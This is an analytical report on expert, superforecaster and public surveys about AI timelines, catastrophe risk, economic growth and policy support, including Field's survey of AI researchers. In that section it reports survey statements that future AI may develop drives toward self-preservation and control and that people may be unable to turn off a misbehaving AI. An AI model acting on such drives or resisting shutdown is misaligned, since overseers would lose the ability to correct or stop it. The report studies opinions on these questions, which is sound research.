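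| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts think faster AI progress would raise the risk of catastrophe, and by a larger factor than it would raise lesser harms. The median expert expects reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 1.5 times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as high.

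But these forecasts are medians for each scenario, and they don't show that people with shorter timelines hold higher risk estimates. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress is 70% likely and puts the risk at 1% if progress is slow and 3% if it is rapid. Ben thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely, but he puts the risk at 4% if progress is slow and 20% if it is rapid. Both believe that speed makes AI more dangerous, yet Ana, who has the shorter timeline, has an overall risk estimate of 2.4%, while Ben's is 5.6%. To find out whether shorter timelines go with higher risk estimates on the panel, researchers would have to compare each member's timeline with their overall risk estimate.

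The medians do indicate how much timelines could matter. Someone who accepts the estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and considers only these two scenarios, would have an overall estimate of 3.6% if they thought rapid progress was 20% likely. If they thought it was 60% likely, their estimate would be 6.8%, less than twice as high. Even switching from certainty that progress will be slow to certainty that it will be rapid would only multiply the estimate by five, whereas the two sides in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Timelines could explain a gap that large only if people also disagreed strongly about what rapid progress would lead to.

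The table below compares the panel's three groups. Its first and third rows come from Wave 8, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and its second row comes from Wave 9.

| Median forecast or share of group | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
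| AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 35% |
| Expect AI to be good for the US overall in the next 20 years | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The groups that expect faster progress think serious harm is more likely, but they are also more optimistic about AI overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in Wave 10, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. The experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher after rapid progress. Someone with a short timeline therefore has reason to expect both more lost benefits from slowing AI down and more danger from not doing so, and it isn't obvious which they will find more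 important.

### Less time to adapt

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said that faster AI progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

This reasoning connects two of the three common explanations for disagreement about AI, timelines and institutional adaptation. If short timelines are dangerous because institutions are slow, their effect on a person's risk estimate should depend on how slow that person thinks institutions are. Someone who expects a government to act within months of a first disaster would have little reason to worry more about AI arriving in 2030 than in 2045. To capture this, a regression needs a term for the product of the two variables, because simply adding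 their separate effects assumes that the effect of one doesn't depend on the level of the other.

Some tournament teams argued that if AI advanced very suddenly, developers might get only a few attempts at making its goals match what people want. This is also an argument about time, because it assumes that researchers could solve the problem if they had longer. Someone who thinks the problem is easy, or hopeless, has less reason to care about when advanced AI arrives.

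### What happened as timelines shortened

AI progress repeatedly outpaced forecasts in 2025 and 2026, which provides a natural test of whether timelines drive risk estimates. If they do, the estimates should have risen as people shortened their timelines.

AI progress soon exceeded some forecasts. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, its author found their mid-January prediction for the year about the length of software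 tasks AI could complete clearly too cautious.

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question it had asked the panel in the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

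These changes in expected impact measure changing timelines only indirectly, because impact also depends on how widely people use AI. The superforecasters' own dates are more direct evidence. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In Wave 8 their median year for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The order of the groups has reversed, although the dates aren't comparable across the two projects because the definitions differ.

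It is much harder to tell whether risk estimates also changed, because the 2022 tournament and LEAP's Wave 9 in 2026 surveyed different experts, and the 2022 group came disproportionately from a movement that takes AI risk seriously. Both used nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. The tournament's AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12%, while the LEAP experts put it at 10% even assuming rapid progress, so the LEAP group's overall estimate is probably lower. These figures give no sign that four years of surprising progress made experts more worried.

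A test of this kind would also need to detect small changes. In the two-scenario example, someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 35% would raise their overall risk estimate from 3.6% to 4.8%. Many people would round both figures to 5%, so an unchanged median would be poor evidence that timelines don't matter.

The institute could run a better test by asking the same people the Wave 9 questions again and checking whether those who had shortened their timelines the most had also raised their risk estimates the most. Because this would compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, lasting traits such as pessimism couldn't produce the result. The institute plans to look for schools of thought among its experts. Once it knows who was most accurate on questions like the programming benchmark, it also plans to see what those people believe about other topics. Either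 project could show whether beliefs about timelines, risks and institutions tend to go together.

### Forecasting a rule and wanting one

In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

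These forecasts don't show what the panelists want, and their reasons concerned what governments are likely to do. Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also noted that new enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction said that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

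The forecast also depends on the question's exact wording. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models had already been released.

The tournament came closer to measuring policy support when participants divided money and researchers among different risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share in every version, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing $50 billion after the tournament. So the two groups usually had the same top priority, even though their extinction estimates differed about eightfold. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even if it deserved less money in total than nuclear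 risk. However, research spending is an easy policy to support, and the exercise doesn't show whether the groups would have agreed on restricting companies.

Concern about AI can also be a reason to oppose government control. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Panelists with higher forecasts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Someone who fears this may have a short timeline and a high risk estimate but still not want a government to decide who can use the most powerful models.

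### Whether the probabilities mean much

Critics have questioned several of the numbers behind these comparisons, including one from LEAP's first wave. Panelists in that wave predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description of progress (slow, moderate or rapid) at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although panelists had not given the probability of each scenario.

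The share of the panel that someone expects to choose a scenario can differ a lot from the probability they give that scenario. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and that 70% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened and 10% if it didn't, should expect a share of 46% on average. The single most likely share is 70%. The institute used the format because it lets researchers score answers to a question that has no objective resolution, and it corrected its description after the critics objected. The problem doesn't affect the Wave 9 risk forecasts, because panelists only had to assume a scenario, not say how likely it was. It would affect any attempt to measure timelines with the first-wave answers.

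Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the question's format. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning, and completed the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

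An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the question, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which one mattered. Experts and superforecasters answered in the same format during the tournament, so format alone didn't create the gap between them, though it could have inflated one group's answers more than the other's.

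Risk estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 surveyed experts gave a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. Most of that difference could come from the definitions, since LEAP requires more than 800 million actual deaths, while the survey Axios describes also counts gaining a dangerous capability.

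A more basic objection is that a single probability is the wrong way to express AI risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, then between one and four of its six sides have stars. Going by the sides you have seen, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, but that figure hides how much of the die you haven't seen. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance.

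Lohn would rather have three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C/(C + N). Lohn applies this to the skeptics and concerned forecasters of the adversarial collaboration, using estimates of 0.1% and 25%. The skeptics' numbers could be C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group's could be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The two groups would then see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn doesn't think the groups believed this, since their arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. But the example shows that we can't work out from the probabilities alone whether two groups disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against one, or both.

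The same approach gives a different interpretation of Wave 9. Suppose that, if progress is slow, an expert assigns 0.01 to catastrophe, 0.49 to no catastrophe (N) and 0.5 to ignorance, which makes the probability of catastrophe 2%. If rapid progress makes the expert less confident that society will adapt, N might fall to 0.09 and ignorance rise to 0.9. The probability is then 10%, although the expert has no new evidence that a catastrophe will happen. These numbers are invented, but they fit the reason panelists gave, which was that rapid progress removes a source of protection.

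Lohn's method also has problems. Its results depend on the rule used to combine experts' answers, people have less practice with its numbers than with probabilities, and any such number is still an attempt to quantify something nobody knows. But distinguishing ignorance from evidence of low risk could matter for policy support. Lohn expects that an honest account of ignorance may make catastrophe look alarmingly plausible and so lead to more aggressive policies. Two people may both put the risk at 1%, one because they have studied the dangers and found strong safeguards, and the other because they have almost nothing to go on. The second person has more reason to want companies to disclose what their systems can do.

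## Economists' forecasts and the policies they support

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how fast AI would improve, how this would affect the American economy and which policies they supported. The economists disagreed much more about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI than about how fast AI would progress. The effects they expected a policy to have did not reliably predict whether they supported it.

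### The groups and the scenarios

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers from American think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The institute usually reports the company and think-tank groups together as "AI experts". Of the economists, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI, and the institute recruited the other two for their prominence.

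The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted finished it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to responses from experienced and North American economists. This weighting cannot correct for other traits that make someone willing to spend that long on forecasts about AI.

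Respondents considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, so a law or a cautious employer could still prevent its use.

| AI progress by the end of 2030 | Freelance software jobs AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Middle half of growth forecasts |
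|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of those that take a person eight hours | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5–2.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all of those that take up to five days | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2–3.0% |
| Rapid | All of them, better than any human freelancer | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9–4.5% |

Without being asked to assume a scenario, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% over the previous five years. Most economists thought substantial AI progress was likely but still expected growth to stay near its recent rate. Their most common reason was that technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, which is also a central argument of the normal-technology view.

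### How the variance decomposition works

Variance measures how spread out numbers are, as the average squared distance from their mean. To find the sources of the spread in the growth forecasts, the researchers imagined drawing a forecaster at random, then a scenario using the probabilities that forecaster gave them, and then a growth rate from the range the forecaster finds plausible in that scenario. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which left two possibilities for AI progress, rapid or not rapid.

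The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. For both forecasters, the uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

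On average the two give rapid progress a 25% chance. Forecaster A accounts for 80% of the imagined draws with rapid progress (0.4/0.5) and 40% of the others (0.6/1.5). Average growth is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6% with rapid progress and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24% without it, a gap of 5.36 points. The total variance has four parts:

- **Uncertainty about growth in a given scenario.** This is the average of the forecasters' own variances: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
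- **Disagreement about growth in a given scenario.** With rapid progress, A is 0.4 points above the average and B is 1.6 points below it, which gives 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. Without rapid progress, the same calculation gives 0.04. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 0.19.
- **Uncertainty about which scenario will happen.** A forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability of p contributes p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B. The average, 0.165, times the squared gap of 5.36² gives 4.74.
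- **Disagreement about the odds.** A's 40% and B's 10% both lie 0.15 from the average, so this part is 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

The table compares the example with the real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | Share in the example | Share for the economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
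| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress | 10.7% | 0.3% |

In the example, disagreement about AI progress contributes more than three times as much to the variance as disagreement about growth in a given scenario, but among the real economists it contributes about one-fiftieth as much. Most of the variance in the real economists' forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure what growth will be, whatever happens to AI.

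The same pattern holds for other groups and outcomes. The two kinds of disagreement account for 14.3% and 0.5% of the variance in the AI experts' growth forecasts to 2030. They account for 39.7% and 0.2% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of labour-force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050.

### Cunningham's contrary claim

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters mostly share the same economic reasoning but differ over whether AI will become capable enough to transform the economy. Some of the best-known opponents fit this description, since their theories are partly compatible but they apply them to very different kinds of AI. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term,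 while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth explodes once AI automates both production and research.

Part of the conflict is about whether to group adoption with AI progress or with economic effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two core disputes, one of which covers both the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption. The decomposition separates progress from adoption, so two economists who expect the same AI in 2030 but disagree about how quickly companies will use it count as disagreeing about effects. This suits a test of the three common explanations, because slow adoption has more to do with institutions than with timelines.

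The two claims may also be about different people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. Few people in the survey were near the top of that range, and the institute accepts that it may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs about progress. Cunningham could be right about why Acemoglu disagrees with someone at an AI company who expects explosive growth, even if most economists disagree with one another for a different reason.

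### How well the result holds up

Economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This disagreement hardly affects the variance because, on average, they expected rapid progress to make little difference to growth by 2030. The published figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point between average growth with and without rapid progress, compared with 5.36 points in the example, and the formula squares this gap.

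The low odds economists gave to rapid progress are not enough to explain the result. If their average odds had stayed the same but each economist had been certain that rapid progress would or wouldn't happen, disagreement about progress would have accounted for about 5% of the variance. If half had been certain it would happen and half certain it wouldn't, that disagreement would have accounted for about 8%, compared with roughly 20% for disagreement about growth in a given scenario.

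Combining the slow and moderate scenarios makes a bigger difference. Someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects moderate progress disagree about AI, but the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation with all three scenarios shows how much this matters:

- Keep the median growth forecasts and change only the odds. An economist who gives the three scenarios 60%, 33.3% and 6.7% should expect growth of 2.29%. One who gives them 16.8%, 63.2% and 20% should expect 2.64%, which is 0.35 points more.
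- Keep the average odds and change only the growth forecasts, from the bottom to the top of the middle half in every scenario. Expected growth rises from 2.03% to 2.90%, or by 0.87 points.

Squaring these differences gives a ratio of about six to one, instead of 50 to one. Disagreement about progress is still the smaller of the two, but it is not negligible.

Respondents may also have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario combines research, creative work and robotics, and the rapid one has no upper limit, so it also covers AI far more capable than the description requires. Some disagreement about AI progress could therefore show up as disagreement about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham, but thinks the effect is small. Respondents whose written reasons departed from the descriptions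 mostly assumed faster progress on mental tasks and slower progress on physical ones.

The dates are another problem. The first growth question covers the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and ends almost a year before the date the scenarios describe, so even very capable AI would have had little time to affect growth. The question about 2045 to 2050 allows plenty of time, and the economists' figures for it are 19.4% and 0.3%. But two people who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 can expect very different AI in 2045, and the method also counts that difference as disagreement about AI's effects.

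The researchers also had to drop some answers. They had not asked for a full range of growth rates under slow or moderate progress, so they inferred one from each person's other answers, and sometimes no range would fit. Suppose forecaster A had given an overall range with a standard deviation of 2 points. That would have contradicted A's other answers, because a 40% chance of 8% growth and a 60% chance of 2% growth already imply a standard deviation of 2.9. According to the paper's text, 11% to 21% of economists' answers were dropped, depending on the question, although its detailed results show 7% for growth to 2030. For the public, 38% were dropped on that question. People who think rapid progress is likely and expect it to change growth a lot are especially likely to fail this check, and their answers would have added most to the disagreement about progress. The researchers also capped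 the tails of the growth distributions at 10% a year, which affects the same kind of person.

Before giving their own odds, respondents saw the average expectations of an earlier panel, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid progress. This may have made their odds more similar. The survey also showed them graphs of past growth, which may have made their economic forecasts more similar too.

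Two simpler comparisons support the main result. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% a year to 2030, while the rest expected 2.2%, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, the institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its monthly expert panel. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but also expected growth of 2.5%.

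It is less clear that the larger share, 16.1%, reflects disagreement about AI's effects. About two-thirds of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, and economists also disagree about growth for reasons unrelated to AI, such as trade wars, immigration and an ageing population. A better measure would be how widely economists vary in how much they raise their growth forecasts from the slow scenario to the rapid one. There is good evidence that timelines explain little of economists' disagreement about growth, but weaker evidence that beliefs about AI's effects explain the rest.

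### Six policies, their expected effects and their support

Respondents then forecast how each of six policies would affect growth and labour-force participation, both in general and assuming rapid AI progress. They also said whether the United States should adopt each policy and how likely it was to do so by the end of 2026. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2030 in percentage points, with the forecast for rapid progress after the slash.

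| Policy | Main terms | Effect on participation | Effect on growth | Economists for / against | Public for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers, for up to two years | +0.5 / +1 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 71.8% / 19.9% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months after losing a job to automation | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% / 17.6% | 64.0% |
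| "Manhattan Project for AI" | About $120 billion a year in federal spending to speed up AI | 0 / 0 | +0.3 / +0.2 | 55.8% / 17.0% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, paid for by a 15% sales tax | −2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 37.4% / 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI electricity use, paid out to consumers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% / 45.9% | 55.2% |
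| Job guarantee | A federally funded job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | +1 / +2 | 0 / 0 | 13.7% / 56.8% | 57.1% |

Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but supported it least. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on participation or growth, yet most of them supported it. Basic income was the only policy they expected to reduce participation, but more of them opposed the compute tax, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary. Across the six policies, the economists' support has a correlation of −0.02 with their general forecasts for participation and 0.44 with those for growth, but with only six policies, the 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

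One explanation is that economists don't value participation for its own sake. A person who takes a guaranteed job counts as participating whether or not the work is useful. Economists who criticised the job guarantee's effect on growth called the programme "expensive make-work" and expected it to draw people away from more productive employers. Some who supported unemployment insurance saw it as a way to keep society stable, which neither growth nor participation measures. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that broader considerations mainly drive economists' policy preferences. This is an inference, because the written reasons it analysed explained the forecasts rather than the preferences.

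The results show that researchers have to ask about the outcomes people care about. A forecast of how much useful work a job guarantee would produce, or of its cost per person helped, might have predicted support well, so the results don't show that forecasts are irrelevant to policy support.

Economists tended to think the policies they supported more were likelier to become law, with a correlation of about 0.75 across the six policies. The three policies that most of them supported were also the three they thought most likely to pass. They may have assumed that legislators would share their objections, or let their hopes influence their forecasts. But even for the policy they thought likeliest, the Manhattan Project for AI, the median forecast was only 15%.

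### Does expecting rapid progress go with wanting a policy?

The institute had the data to check whether people who gave higher odds to rapid progress were more likely to support particular policies, but it didn't publish that comparison. It split respondents by their odds of rapid progress only to compare their economic forecasts, and it reported policy support only for whole groups. The study therefore provides no person-level evidence on whether timelines predict policy support.

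Comparing the groups is a weak substitute.

| Group | Average probability of moderate or rapid progress | Forecast effect of the job guarantee on participation in 2030 | Support for the job guarantee | Support for the Manhattan Project for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | +1 / +2 | 13.7% | 55.8% |
| AI experts | 62% | +1.1 / +1.8 | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | +1.7 / +2 | 28.9% | 21.1% |
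| Public | 59% | +2 / +2 | 57.1% | 44.6% |

Economists and the public had similar expectations of AI progress, and they expected the same effect from a job guarantee if progress was rapid. Yet the public was four times as likely to support a job guarantee, so these forecasts can't explain much of the gap. Income, training in economics, or party and ideology might explain it, but the institute reports no results for party or ideology.

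Forecasts and policy support could still be strongly related within a group. Overall support for a job guarantee among economists could be 13.7% even if most of those who expected rapid progress favoured it and almost all the others opposed it. A sample of 69 would usually be large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.33 between the odds respondents gave to rapid progress and their support for a policy, but would often miss a weaker one. The sample of 401 members of the public would usually be large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14.

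The institute also asked about support without specifying a scenario. Asking which policies respondents would want *if* progress turned out to be rapid would have shown whether their support depends on the speed of AI. Their written reasons suggest that it might for some. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with very fast automation, and one thought that $1,000 a month would discourage work less in a much richer country. Many respondents also expected rapid progress to make basic income and similar policies more likely to pass, but that forecast doesn't show whether they would support those policies.

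### What carries over to risk policy

None of the six policies is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so they bear on AI risk policy only by analogy. Someone can oppose a job guarantee because they think it wastes labour and still support licences for the most capable models. People can also reasonably disagree about whether higher labour-force participation is good in itself, whereas almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction. Forecasts of how much a policy would reduce extinction risk might therefore predict support better than the economists' forecasts did.

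Two of the policies would directly affect AI development, the Manhattan Project by speeding it up and the compute tax by making it more expensive. AI experts expected the Manhattan Project to add 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth by 2030, more than the economists expected, but they were much less likely than the economists to support it. The institute suggests they may have worried that the government would displace more efficient private research. They may also have worried about the dangers of faster progress, but the survey had no question about catastrophic risk that could be used to distinguish these motives.

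The same design would work for AI risk policy. Researchers could ask people how likely they think each scenario is, how likely a catastrophe would be in each, how much a licence requirement would change that likelihood, and whether they would support the requirement in each scenario. They would also need to ask about the requirement's drawbacks, including the power it gives officials, because the economists' answers on the job guarantee show that people can expect a policy to achieve its most obvious aim and still reject it.

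## AI researchers' views of AI and of the pace of development

Field's survey of 111 AI experts tests whether people who think AI will have goals of its own also want more safety work or slower development, and does so more directly than the forecasting studies. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study.

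### Tools and agents

Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated statements and found two clusters. Experts with the "AI as controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Experts with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect AI to have drives toward self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Beliefs about whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration were only weakly related to either view.

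The network shows which statements are correlated, but not that experts form two camps, because the same correlations could appear if most experts' views were in the middle. Some of the links are also almost true by definition. For example, someone who thinks people overstate catastrophic risks is bound to be less keen on researchers worrying about them.

The professional groups' average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show more clearly which statements divide people.

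| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |
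| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

These groups differed least on the two statements about AI goals. Safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, but very different answers on whether people could turn it off.

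The safety group appears to have had only seven members, since its averages are all multiples of one-seventh. Even so, the gaps on turning AI off and on overstated risks are at least three times their standard errors (the typical size of chance variation), while the gap on self-preservation is smaller than its standard error. The group's members are alumni of a fellowship and may not be typical of safety researchers.

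Answers about when to build AGI reflect policy views more directly than a person's job does, and they show the same pattern. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 for agreement that people can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. Field found similar differences on the other technical statements, including the two about AI goals. People who see AI as an agent therefore tend to want slower development, though pairwise correlations can't separate the belief about goals from doubts about control.

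### A low bar for concern

Field reports that 78% of experts (77% in the detailed results) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to at least 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that researchers should take catastrophe seriously and that some of them already worry too much.

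Agreeing with the statement about concern shows that someone considers safety important, but not that they support a policy, because the statement is about researchers' attitudes rather than government action. Field's statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time doesn't measure policy support any better. Only 17% agreed with it, and industry respondents rejected it slightly more firmly than safety researchers did. The question about when to build AGI comes closest to measuring policy support, although it isn't about a particular policy.

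### Knowing the literature

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

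Experts who knew AI safety terms were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is only three or four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which is weaker than Field's cut-off for the belief network.

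Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the influence could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and those who find the first few arguments weak may stop reading. Recruiting through a safety fellowship also adds respondents who are both knowledgeable and concerned, which would produce a correlation even if none existed among other experts.

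Field's randomised reading experiment is a better test of cause. The texts were an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about several dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise may have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This suggests that a little information doesn't change many minds, but the evidence is weak because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and a short passage doesn't make anyone familiar with a field.

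### What the 3% figure measures

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a much larger survey from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 randomly chosen people who had published AI-related papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses from about 90 countries. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from only 4.3% of those invited.

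The survey's best-known finding is that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. It comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, malicious use in 10.6%, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the impact on jobs in 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

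The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%, or somewhat less because some answers fell into more than one category. Karanam, the survey's main coder, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Even the broader total is only about half the share who named malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use (nearly 25%).

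The wording of the question matters more. A researcher who gives human extinction a 10% chance could still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because misinformation is already doing harm. The malicious use category doesn't separate minor crimes from an attack that kills millions. The 3% therefore measures what comes to mind first and can't be used as a risk estimate.

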